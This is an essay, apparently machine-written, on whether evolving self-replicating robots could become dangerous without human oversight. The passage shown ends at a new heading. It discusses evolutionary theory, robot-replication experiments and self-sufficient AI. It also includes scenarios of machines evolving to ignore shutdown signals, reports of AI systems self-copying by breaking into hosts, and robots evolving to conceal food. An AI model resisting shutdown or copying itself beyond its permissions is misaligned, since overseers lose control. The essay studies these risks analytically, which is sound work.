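# Could robots evolve into a danger without human oversight?

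## What is the argument about evolving robots?

In evolutionary robotics, engineers design robot bodies or their control programs by repeated variation and selection. A computer produces many variants of a design, a test ranks them, and the next round starts from the better ones. Most of this work runs in simulation, but some researchers want to do it with physical robots in places that people cannot easily reach. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) mentions mines, nuclear power plants and sites beyond Earth. This prospect has revived an old fear that such a process could continue with nobody in charge and produce machines that compete with people much as animals compete with one another.

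Imagine a mine whose owners have left a few dozen robots to dig, repair one another and build replacements out of ore and scrap. Each new robot starts from a copy of an older robot's design file, and the copying introduces small errors. Most errors do harm or make no difference, but one gives a robot room for a second battery, so it runs longer and builds more replacements, which also have the second battery. Years later the owners decide that there are too many robots and transmit a shutdown signal. Nearly all the robots stop, but a few have a faulty receiver, so they keep digging and build a new generation with the same fault. The designs that remain are those that led to more copies, so robots can come to resist shutdown without anyone designing them to, and without needing to dislike their owners or know that they exist.

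In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry reaches the same conclusion from Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and ends up with two brooms fetching water. Boudry points out that if the brooms also vary, each blow of the axe leaves behind the ones that are harder to destroy.

### Lewontin's conditions, applied to a robot

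Whether anything like the mine could happen depends on conditions that biologists worked out for living things. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so a variant that leaves many copies has offspring that also leave many.

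As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. The conditions don't require DNA or cells, and Lewontin applied them to molecules as well as animals. Specialists still disagree about details of the definition, mostly the role of random drift, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats it as a generally accepted summary. In a 1985 restatement, which Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions necessary as well as sufficient. This means that blocking any one of them would stop machines from evolving this way.

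To apply the conditions to robots, Eiben and colleagues distinguish the "phenotype", which is the physical robot and its behaviour, from the "genotype", which is the specification from which a factory or another robot builds it. Reproduction then has two steps. First, a program makes a new genotype, either by randomly changing one parent's file (mutation) or by mixing two parents' files (recombination), which is ordinary computing. Then something has to build the machine that the file describes, which is the hard step. Genotypes can be very short. In a Lausanne experiment that Popular Science (2009) described, 264 bits governed how each robot reacted to what it sensed.

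The physical robot runs out of charge or fits through a gap, but only its file passes to the next generation, so a robot that loses a wheel in a rockfall does not pass that loss on to its offspring. Philosophers of biology call the thing that meets the environment as a whole an "interactor", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces to a 1980 paper by David Hull. Robots could blur the line between the two levels in a way that animals mostly cannot, by writing what they have learned into their own files before copying them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect evolving AI systems to inherit acquired traits in this way, and Steels finds the potential speed alarming.

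Variation is the condition that machines could most easily fail to meet. Digital copying can be exact, and engineers have built machines that assembled perfect replicas of themselves, and so could not evolve. People can also suppress variation on purpose. In Read the Sequences' *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanomachines so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole file. A copying error would then produce a machine that doesn't work instead of a slightly different one. The robots in the mine evolved only because nobody had taken that precaution.

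Inheritance requires each new robot to resemble the particular robot it came from. If the mine's owners sent the same control program to every machine each night, a robot whose program had changed in a useful way would lose that change by morning, and selection could not build on it. Sharing improvements has a similar effect. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that when improvements pass freely between lineages, as they do between AI developers, the lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens.

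Evolution also requires differences in reproduction, and an ordinary industrial robot does not meet this condition. A welding arm may outperform its neighbour for ten years and leave no copies. Its manufacturer may sell more arms of a good model, which is a kind of difference in reproduction, but customers and engineers bring it about.

One line of algebra, Price's equation, shows how the conditions work together. In its simplest form it reads

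Δz = cov(v, z)

where z is some trait, Δz is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and v is relative fitness. Fitness is the expected number of copies a variant leaves, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. Take ten robots, five with a second battery (z = 1) and five without (z = 0). Those with the battery leave 1.2 copies each on average, the others 0.8. The next generation has six robots with the second battery and four without, so the average of z has gone from 0.5 to 0.6. The covariance gives the same figure: 0.6 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.1. If all ten robots had the battery, or if both kinds left equally many copies, the covariance would be zero and nothing would change. The short form also assumes faithful inheritance. If the factory handed out batteries by lot, the advantage would be gone a generation later.

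Yudkowsky uses the equation to argue that competition among things that replicate is not enough for complex adaptations to evolve. Companies, for example, compete, have limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent too weakly for selection to accumulate over many generations. This counts against the fear that robots would evolve into a danger simply because they replicate and compete.

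### Natural selection and human-controlled selection

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what causes the differences in reproduction, and much of the disagreement about machines is over that question. In natural selection, nobody chooses which organisms reproduce more. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 25, a flask that starts with equal numbers of each will hold twice as many of the faster strain as the slower after 100 minutes, and 64 times as many after ten hours if the broth lasts.

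A selection pressure is any feature of the surroundings that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin reports a clear example from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, where strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. The selection pressure was a chemical that interferes with copying. In its presence, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

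In human-controlled selection, people decide which variants multiply. The roboticist Fumiya Iida, in *How we built a robot that can evolve*, describes a "mother" robot that builds small crawlers from one to five plastic cubes with a motor inside, tests how well they move, and bases the next batch on the best designs. Smithsonian Magazine reported five experiments of ten generations each. By the end, the best crawlers did the task twice as fast as the best of the first generation. Iida's team controlled the selection by setting the test, without judging each crawler themselves. A crawler that moved poorly but was good at something else would have left no descendants.

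Engineers also call the score on such a test "fitness", which can be confusing. National Geographic's *Evolving Robotspeak* describes an experiment in which robots with randomly wired control networks reached about 160 points a trial within a few dozen generations. Those points became fitness in the biologist's sense only because the experimenters copied the high scorers. The mine has no such score, and a robot's fitness there is just the number of later robots with its design.

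Boudry and Friederich call human-controlled selection "domestication" and uncontrolled selection, in which machines multiply or disappear without a human deciding, "going feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between a "breeder" and an "ecosystem" scenario. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) also allows for physical systems that combine the two, where selection depends on both a user's task score and the environment. A robot in such a system would have to please its owner and also stay charged long enough to reproduce.

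The distinction matters because both kinds of selection can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three: they differ in algorithms and data, developers adapt new ones from old ones, and the more accurate, cheap or self-preserving ones tend to replace the rest. Boudry and Friederich can accept all of this and still deny that selfish machines will result, because the ancestors of sheepdogs also met the conditions.

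### The sceptical argument

A common reply to the fear is that its conditions are very demanding and that nothing now comes near them. Different people have made different parts of this reply. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Dangerous drives, such as a drive to survive, to dominate or to gather resources, come from natural selection.
2. Natural selection of that kind needs scarce resources and real competition for them.
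3. It also needs very many robots. People often put the number at millions a year.
4. The robots must multiply, and succeed or fail, without human supervision.
5. These conditions do not hold.
6. Evolution inside a computer simulation is no substitute, because nothing there rewards acting in the real world.

It would follow that robots are not going to evolve into a danger, at least not while the fifth premise stays true.

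The closest published argument to this one is Slate's *The Philosophical Argument Against A.I. Killing Us All* (2016). It argues that computers are no threat because they have no wants, and that they have developed none because they live in a very simple environment of incoming and outgoing bits, with ample "food" and no threats or rewards. It adds that anyone who did want to create machines with wants should put robots in a lethally complex environment and let the successful ones reproduce. The essay predicts that such robots would also develop a moral sense, but Lewontin's conditions don't justify that optimism.

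The whole argument depends on its first premise, that a machine must evolve in order to seek survival or power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the case for this premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. If a machine can come to seek survival or power without evolving, robots could be dangerous even if the other five premises are true. Boudry is sympathetic to the first premise but allows one exception, that somebody might program such a drive directly.

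The claim about scarcity is too strong. The bacteria in Lewontin's flask have more food than they can use, yet natural selection still occurs, and Lewontin writes that competition for a scarce resource "is not integral to the argument." A weaker version may be true, in which selection without scarcity produces only faster copying, while aggression and hoarding evolve only when resources are scarce. That depends on whether scarcity makes robots compete, and on what competition selects for.

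The figure of millions of robots a year has no standard source, and the number of robots alone would not settle much. How far robots would evolve through selection also depends on the number of generations, the size of each advantage and how often useful variants arise. The premise needs an estimate of how many robots and generations it would take for robots to evolve into a danger.

Having no human oversight could mean that people don't build the robots, or that they don't control which ones are copied. Iida's mother robot built its crawlers without human help, but it chose among them by a standard people had set. One can therefore ask whether robots can build new robots without people, and whether human choice of which ones to copy keeps them safe.

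The fifth premise is about the present, and it could be true of robots but false of programs. A program can make another program without ore, motors or an assembly line, so it matters whether software can evolve on real computers before any robot does. The sixth premise, about simulation, depends on whether evolution in a simulated world selects for acting in the real one.

### Who has taken the fear seriously

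The novelist Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot", a human advises the dying robots to breed like animals. Among today's researchers, Hendrycks takes the danger seriously, as do Eiben and colleagues, who think that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm. Iida, who has built evolving robots, expects them to stay within human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree with Boudry that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) shows that they disagree about how near it is.

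In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, also a geneticist, and two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer replies that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. Self-improvement is not enough, in Bodmer's view, because a program that rewrites itself is still one program. Bodmer does see dangers that don't depend on evolution, among them an unintended nuclear explosion and drones that become autonomous weapons.

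Bodmer's condition is hard for robots to meet and much easier for software. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they broke into host computers to do it. A robot that copied its design file in the same way would have completed only the first step of reproduction. The copy would still need a body, and someone or something would have to supply the motors, batteries and chips.

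## Can robots build new robots without people?

Robots can already do some of the work of making new robots, but people still make the components that are hardest to produce. The first step, writing a new design file, has become easy. *Text2Robot* (2024) describes software that turns a user's written description into a robot design and adjusts the body and the control program together. The researchers print the body on a commercial 3D printer and add off-the-shelf servo motors. Assembly takes minutes, but only because other people have already mined the metal, wound the motors and made the electronics.

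### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. His lectures on the subject, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, begin with a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs both a full description of the product and the means of producing it. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before, yet living things have become more complicated over time.

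Von Neumann's solution has three units. The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier takes in a description and puts out two copies of it. The controller switches the other two on in the right order. Now attach to this machine a description of the machine itself, and reproduction goes as follows:

1. The copier turns the one description into two.
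2. The constructor uses up one of them to build a second constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and lets it go.

If M stands for the three units and d for their description, the sequence is M + d → M + 2d → 2M + d. The parent ends up without a description and can't reproduce. If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the result is 2M + 2d, and both machines can reproduce again.

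The machine has to carry out the description to build a new machine, and also copy the description into it. Without that copy, the new machine would have no instructions and could not reproduce. A description that included a full description of itself would need another one inside that, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that copying the description without interpreting it avoids this regress. Cells likewise both carry out and copy the instructions in their DNA.

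Von Neumann also saw that such machines could evolve. Suppose a machine's description includes an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the next machine unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of the extra device produces a machine that works differently and passes the change on. The second battery in the imagined mine is an example of such a change.

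The scheme shows that self-copying machines are logically possible, but it assumes that the machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and von Neumann put off the question of energy. He admitted that by assuming the parts he had thrown out half of the problem, which "may be the more important half." He also warned against choosing parts that are too capable, because then the problem disappears by definition. His own parts were simple, such as girders, switches and muscles, and he guessed that a machine would need millions of them before it could build another as complex as itself. Most of the reproducing robots that engineers have built since then use far fewer and far more capable parts.

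### What engineers have built

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) connected artificial evolution to an automatic builder, which they believed nobody had done before. Their program, GOLEM, started with 200 empty designs and randomly added and altered bars, motors and artificial neurons. For 300 to 600 generations, designs that travelled farther across a simulated floor were more likely to have offspring. A 3D printer then produced the bodies of three successful designs, with working joints, and people snapped in standard motors. One robot crawled almost exactly as far as in the simulation, adjusted for its smaller size. The other two covered only 38% and 27% of their simulated distances because their limbs slipped.

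All three of Lewontin's conditions held inside the simulation, but the printed robots had no descendants. How well they crawled did not affect later designs, so the physical robots did not meet the condition of differences in reproduction. They also had no sensors, and *Triangle of Life* (Eiben, 2013) does not count them as self-contained autonomous robots.

Five years later, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) reported in *Self-reproducing machines* that robots had built copies of themselves without a printer. Each robot was a stack of cubes about ten centimetres wide. According to Weiss in Science News, every cube contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, and its two halves could swivel against each other. A Cornell University release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes bent over and set its top cube on the table. The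 remaining three picked up more cubes from "feeding stations" and added them to the new stack. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing up.

The experimenters kept the feeding stations full, and the robots drew power from contacts in the table. Every copy was identical, so there was no variation. Eiben and colleagues add that there was no inheritance either, because each new cube already contained the whole replication program before the parent picked it up. Von Neumann also warned about this case, in which the parts are so capable that little remains for the reproducing machine to do.

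The Cambridge "mother robot" brought physical testing into the process. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used an industrial arm with a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle to build crawlers out of plain wooden cubes and larger cubes that contained a motor, a battery and a small computer. A crawler's genotype had one to five genes, one per cube. Each gene specified how the arm should turn the unfinished crawler, which cube it should pick up, where it should glue the cube, and how any motor in the cube should move. A camera measured how fast the crawler moved. The fastest designs passed unchanged into the next generation, and a program filled the other places by mutating or recombining genotypes, with faster crawlers more likely to become parents.

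Each of the five experiments ran for ten generations of ten crawlers, for a total of 500 designs. In an essay for a general audience, Iida mentions "hundreds" of repetitions, which fits the number of crawlers better than the number of generations. In the most successful experiment, the average speed of the three best crawlers rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. The smallest percentage gain was 44%, from 5.0 to 7.2, in an experiment that started with good designs from the earlier ones.

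People provided the cubes, took every crawler apart by hand and cleaned off the glue. In the fifth experiment, an operator also held up unstable crawlers while the arm worked on them and switched off motors that might have caused damage. This experiment produced the widest range of bodies. The operator's help may not fully explain that result, because the researchers had also made large mutations more likely. But a separate calculation also suggests that the arm's limits reduced the variety available for selection. When the researchers generated 1.25 million random genotypes on a computer, removing the arm's limits on weight, reach, stability and gluing raised their measure of diversity from 8.9 to 35.6.

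The design files met all of Lewontin's conditions, though people had set the test that determined which files multiplied. The crawlers played no role in building their successors. The arm did that, and because it wasn't part of their lineage, no mutation in a crawler could improve it. Iida, in *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, accepts that the crawlers are too simple to become mothers but sees no reason why later ones couldn't. Iida still expects such robots to always remain under control, because engineers build technology up piece by piece and understand why each piece works. This isn't very convincing as a general argument, since the same essay praises the robots for designs that surprised their makers. The experiment itself was safe because the crawlers could only crawl and people took them apart afterwards.

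In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, robots with genotypes shared an environment, and a new robot joined them after its "birth", whereas the Cambridge experiments had only one crawler at a time. Eiben and colleagues present the Robot Baby Project as a demonstration of reproduction and do not claim it achieved hands-free construction, which came later. Variation and inheritance were possible in such a system, but showing that robots can have offspring is far from producing a population in which some designs leave more offspring than others over many generations.

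The most ambitious attempt is the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which began as a collaboration between four British and Dutch universities. In its production system, which Eiben and colleagues date to 2019, printers make the rigid parts of a body, robot arms combine them with components from a store, and a computer installs the control program. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben describe a plan to run a physical population alongside a simulated one, using the same kind of genotype for both so that a physical robot could have a simulated parent. They also wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve, mainly because of the limits of 3D printing. In *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop*, Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues (2024) still described design and production without human intervention as a possibility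 that new technology opens up.

Engineers normally know what a robot is for before they design its hardware. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, which describes the project's production system, explains that here the hardware comes first and determines which bodies can evolve. People designed five components for the platform: a "head" with the computer, a wheel, a sensor, a jointed limb and a castor. Evolution can shape the chassis and place up to eight components on it, but it can't add new kinds of component.

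The latest work on this platform, *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026), compares ways of encoding the shape of the chassis. In its tests, a compact geometric formula gave the best mix of variety and performance when combined with an algorithm that keeps the best design of each type. The robots explored simulated arenas, and a program checked that each design could be built. An earlier version of the method could produce and test 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors. This is impressive, but it speeds up design, which was already the easy step.

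### The parts robots cannot make

Production closure is the share of a robot's parts, materials and assembly that robots can supply without human work. For the systems above, the account looks roughly like this:

| What a new robot needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Design file | A program mutates or recombines older files |
| Body and simple joints | A 3D printer makes them from bought plastic |
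| Assembly | A robot arm can do it, if people have designed the parts to suit the arm |
| Motors, batteries and sensors | People buy them or build them in advance |
| Processors | Chip plants make them, with human staff |
| Metals, plastics and glue | Human-run mines and chemical plants |
| Electricity | The power grid |
| Taking old robots apart | People, in the Cambridge experiments |

How close a machine comes to reproducing by itself therefore depends on what its surroundings provide. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built the cubes, gives the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest but terribly in outer space. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called everything that a self-copying machine needs from outside its *Rahmen*, or frame. According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the same history, he judged a machine's autonomy by how complicated its frame had to be.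 Zuse started building an automatic assembly machine from standard parts but gave it up in 1974.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, treat closure as a problem of matter, energy and information. The system has to make every kind of part, in large enough quantities and fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, and the system must then make that machine's parts too, which can create new gaps.

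Studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure, the share of a product that can be made without imports, at 90 to 96% for particular products, none of them self-copying machines. The missing few per cent are called "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that animals must eat because their bodies can't make them. A lunar factory with 96% closure would need only a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth. But a robot with 96% of its parts doesn't work, and if each robot needs one imported processor, there can never be more working robots than imported processors.

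Chips are the hardest vitamin part to do without. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh 35,000 times as much as a chip. At one chip a minute, the machine would need about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, without having made any of its own frame or motors. They see no law of nature against complete closure, and they point out that the factories of the United States can together produce more factories. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex came close to closure for cars, with ore, coal and rubber arriving from Ford's own mines and plantations. But both examples depended on human workers, and both are enormous, so we can't infer from them how small a self-copying factory could be.

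Incomplete closure limits the growth of a robot population more than it limits evolution. Selection can change a population that stays the same size, as long as new robots replace old ones. The Cambridge team could build so many crawlers because it reused the cubes, and robots could likewise reuse motors and chips from broken machines until the parts wore out. Robots could also use new parts made by people and still evolve, as rats do while eating food that people grow. Lewontin's conditions require only that some designs get more of the available chips than others and pass on the traits that helped them, whoever makes the chips. So people could make every motor and processor and still not control which robots multiplied, although they could stop the process by cutting off supplies.

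### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calls the extreme case "self-sufficient AI". AI systems would have the robots, factories, mines and chip plants they need to maintain themselves and keep increasing their numbers without any human labour, even if every person died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

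Cotra and Lee disagree partly over what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the problem is mostly their "brains". If that is right, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful, and companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and fine control, and a human body works for decades, partly by healing itself. Even with excellent software, a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth much. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't.

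They also differ over the many odd jobs that keep an economy going. Lee mentions miners, loggers and the people who climb telephone poles. He thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip plant exists only in the heads of its staff, so rebuilding the industry from textbooks could take decades. Cotra replies that chip production is a bottleneck, which gives companies strong reasons to train AI to do it, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Better AI would probably help with the unwritten knowledge, but it is less clear how much it would help with worn motors, which are a problem of materials and cost as well as intelligence.

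Present factories fit Lee's description better than Cotra's forecast. Cotra herself describes factories that are almost fully automated, except that people still pick things up and put them down. Lee says a humanoid makes little sense for most tasks, because a simpler robot can do 90% of the job if a person brings it the box of parts. He expects people to keep doing a shrinking but necessary share of the work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map that whole chain of work and track how the number of people falls.

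Cotra also allows for a route without humanoids, in which a highly intelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle show why small size could help by calculating that a proposed molecular arm of four million atoms, placing a million atoms a second, would handle its own mass in about four seconds, compared with 24 days for the chip machine. But the arm existed only as a design, and the calculation assumes it would work.

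### Where variation would come from

Even if a factory needed no people, its robots would not evolve if it copied their design files exactly. In the experiments, variation came from programs written to produce it. GOLEM made at least one random change to every new design. The Cambridge program also mutated its design files but discarded any that the arm could not build or that would not make a sensible crawler. When the researchers randomly mutated valid genotypes, about 19% of those with one gene failed this check, as did 55% of those with three. Some failed only because of the arm's limits, but the figures still fit von Neumann's expectation that most random changes to a complicated machine would do harm.

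Faults are another source, but only if they reach the design file, as the receiver fault in the mine must have done. Ordinary error checking would make such faults rare.

Software that redesigns robots could supply variation even if copying were perfect. *More Recent Developments* traces the idea to work in the 1970s by Richard Laing, who showed in a simple model that a machine could reproduce by inspecting itself and so pass on changes it had acquired. In 1991 J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin considered artificial organisms that deliberately rewrite their own genetic material. An AI system running a robot factory could do this without waiting for accidental changes, and could alter several parts at once so that they still fit together. If factories did not share their improvements, and some obtained more metal, power or chips than others, the versions that did better could spread without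 anyone choosing them.

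## Does scarcity make robots compete, and what does competition select for?

In *Crabs on the Island*, a 1958 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a military engineer called Cookling lands on a desert island with a small machine and several crates of iron, copper and zinc. He and his assistant, Bud, leave the metal in heaps around the island and set the machine down in the sun. It looks like a crab, and its only purpose is to cut up metal and build more crabs. By the second evening there are eight crabs, and after four days there are more than four thousand.

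Cookling wants a weapon that can eat an enemy's tanks and guns, and he is counting on natural selection to perfect the design. Each crab copies its own body instead of the original, so it passes on its small defects and improvements, and Lewontin's three conditions hold. Cookling expects the crabs to eat one another when the metal runs out, and the best to survive.

In Dneprov's story, scarcity causes some fighting but not a war. On the fifth day about twenty crabs crowd around a pit of zinc, and two of them fight over one piece. The winner cuts up the loser and turns it into a new crab. But when all the metal is gone, most of the crabs wander about with full batteries and nothing to build. To start a war, Cookling has to throw them cobalt, because he has designed them to attack one another once they have tasted it. Small, fast crabs then win all afternoon, but they have no batteries, so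 they stop when the sun goes down and slow giants eat them. This disappoints Cookling, who has no use for slow saboteurs. One of the giants later kills him for the metal in his teeth.

Even in the story, scarcity causes only a few fights until an engineer triggers a behaviour he built in. The winning design also depends on things he never thought about, such as the time of sunset.

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum finds the crab story too pessimistic in his Nautilus essay *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?* He argues that resources are limited, so the crabs must eventually run out of material, and that something will evolve to eat them. This is a good argument against machines that multiply forever, but scarcity made the crabs more dangerous to the people on the island. Bud and Cookling were fairly safe while there was plenty of metal in the heaps. As the heaps ran out,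 the crabs came into the tent and cut open a water can.

Kershenbaum is also less optimistic about machines clever enough to design their own offspring. They could do without random mutation, but they would still face rivals as capable as themselves, and "if exploitation pays, exploitation will happen." When exploitation benefits a machine depends on what is scarce and who can get it.

### Selection when there is enough for everyone

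Take two variants of a self-copying robot in a place with unlimited metal, power and room. Variant A makes 1.10 copies per cycle, counting the robot itself if it survives, so 100 robots become 110. Variant B makes 1.12. Start with 990 robots of type A and 10 of type B. After t cycles, the ratio of B to A is

B/A = (10/990) × (1.12/1.10)ᵗ

The two are equally common when (1.12/1.10)ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), or about 255 cycles. By then B has risen from 1% of the population to half, without taking anything from A. There would be more than 35 trillion robots of each type.

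Suppose the site can support only 1,000 robots, and that after each copying cycle robots fail at random until 1,000 remain. Random failures remove the same fraction of both types, so they don't change the ratio between them, and B still needs about 255 cycles to reach half the population. By then, A has fallen from 990 robots to 500. After 510 cycles only about ten A robots remain, and after about 640 we would expect fewer than one.

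Variant A still copies itself as fast as before. A hundred A robots become 110 each cycle, but when nearly all their neighbours are type B, only about 98 of those 110 keep a place. Selection therefore doesn't need scarcity, but under scarcity even a small difference in copying speed makes the slower variant disappear.

Robots that multiply will also eventually create scarcity themselves. A thousand robots multiplying at these rates pass a million after 73 cycles, when the faster variant, B, still makes up less than 4% of them. They will run short of something long before B takes over. The sceptical argument is therefore wrong to treat scarcity as a separate condition that might or might not hold.

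People could prevent a shortage by regularly switching off some of the robots, but that would favour robots with faulty receivers, as in the imagined mine. If people shut down 5% of the robots each cycle and the robots are otherwise equal, a variant that doesn't respond to the shutdown signal grows from 1% to half of the population in about 90 cycles. That is nearly three times as fast as B spread, and it happens with more than enough metal for every robot. This counts against the weaker claim that selection without scarcity can only produce faster copying.

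Fighting is harder to explain without scarcity, because it takes time and risks damage. A robot benefits from fighting only if it can get something from another robot with less effort and risk than from its surroundings. This could be true even with unlimited ore, because unscrewing a motor from a neighbour may be much quicker than making one.

### Thrift, theft and moving away

When a resource does run short, the traits that do best depend partly on whether a robot can keep others away from it. For example, two robots might each have a heap of 120 kilograms of scrap. The thrifty one needs 8 kilograms to build a new robot. The wasteful one needs 10, but collects scrap one and a half times as fast. If each can guard its heap, the thrifty robot builds 15 new robots and the wasteful one builds 12.

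If they share a single heap of 240 kilograms, speed matters more. Assuming the offspring don't collect scrap themselves, the wasteful robot gets 144 kilograms and builds 14 offspring, while the thrifty one gets 96 and builds 12. The wasteful design now spreads, although the same amount of scrap has produced fewer robots in total. A robot that left some scrap for later would do even worse, because its rival would take it.

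Guarding a resource has downsides too, and some resources are easier to guard than others. A robot can block a charging point or sit on a pit of zinc, but it can't keep rivals out of the sunlight across a whole desert. We should expect robots to fight over resources that are concentrated in a few places and valuable enough to justify the damage. When resources are thinly spread, a robot would usually do better to look for more.

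Whether theft is worthwhile depends on defence in the same way. Suppose a motor takes ten hours to build, and trying to steal one takes an hour. If half the attempts fail, and each failure means four hours of repairs, getting a motor by theft takes six hours on average, which is less than building one. If nine attempts in ten fail, it takes 46 hours. Thieves also can't take over completely, because some robots have to build the motors. Similarly, in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, so they needed those programs as hosts.

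Crowding can also select for robots that leave the site where people put them. In a full mine, a new robot gets a place only when another robot loses one, and that robot may well be its parent or a sibling with the same design. So a design that sends some of its offspring elsewhere loses little in the mine. Most of them may break down on the way, but if a few reach an untouched deposit, they can multiply there at the full rate.

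These are toy calculations, and the real numbers could be very different. But they show that "competition" can mean several things, so knowing that robots compete isn't enough to predict whether they will become aggressive. Experiments with evolving robots have tested some of the possibilities. In the experiments below, only the control programs evolved, and the robots kept the bodies that researchers had designed.

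### Robots that hid their food

In one experiment, competition for food led robots to conceal it. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a "food" source at one end and a "poison" source at the other. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. A robot gained a point for every unit of time it spent near the food and lost a point for every unit near the poison. Robots could also give off blue light, visible to the others, without losing points.

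Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. Each population had 100 of these groups. After each round, a program selected the 20% of robots with the highest scores, mutated and recombined their genomes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. The experiment ran for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

At first the robots flashed their blue lights at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, the area around the food became bluer than the rest of the arena. Robots then evolved to move towards blue light. This helped them find the food but crowded the robots already feeding, so robots that stayed dark near the food did better.

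From about the fiftieth generation on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food. When the researchers instead forced the robots to keep flashing at random, blue light remained a good guide to the food and the robots' attraction to it kept growing.

The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food, and 11% of them still had their lights on more than half the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As fewer robots lit up near the food, blue light became a less reliable sign of it, so robots followed the light less. Lighting up then attracted fewer rivals, and selection against it weakened until it was only strong enough to offset new mutations. Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment cut the flashing near food by a third.

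The robots' behavior need not count as lying. Each robot had only 33 genes, which set the connections between its sensors, wheels and light, and nothing in the experiment required it to represent what other robots knew. Still, the result suggests that human-controlled selection can produce behavior people did not select for. The researchers chose the score, which rewarded feeding, and decided how many robots would reproduce. The robots that evolved fed well, but they also concealed the food's location.

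The crowding was probably essential. The program ranked all 1,000 robots together, so helping nine neighbours to score more points would hardly have affected a robot's own chance of reproducing. If there had been room for all ten to feed, selection would have done little to favour robots that stayed dark.

### Cooperation between relatives

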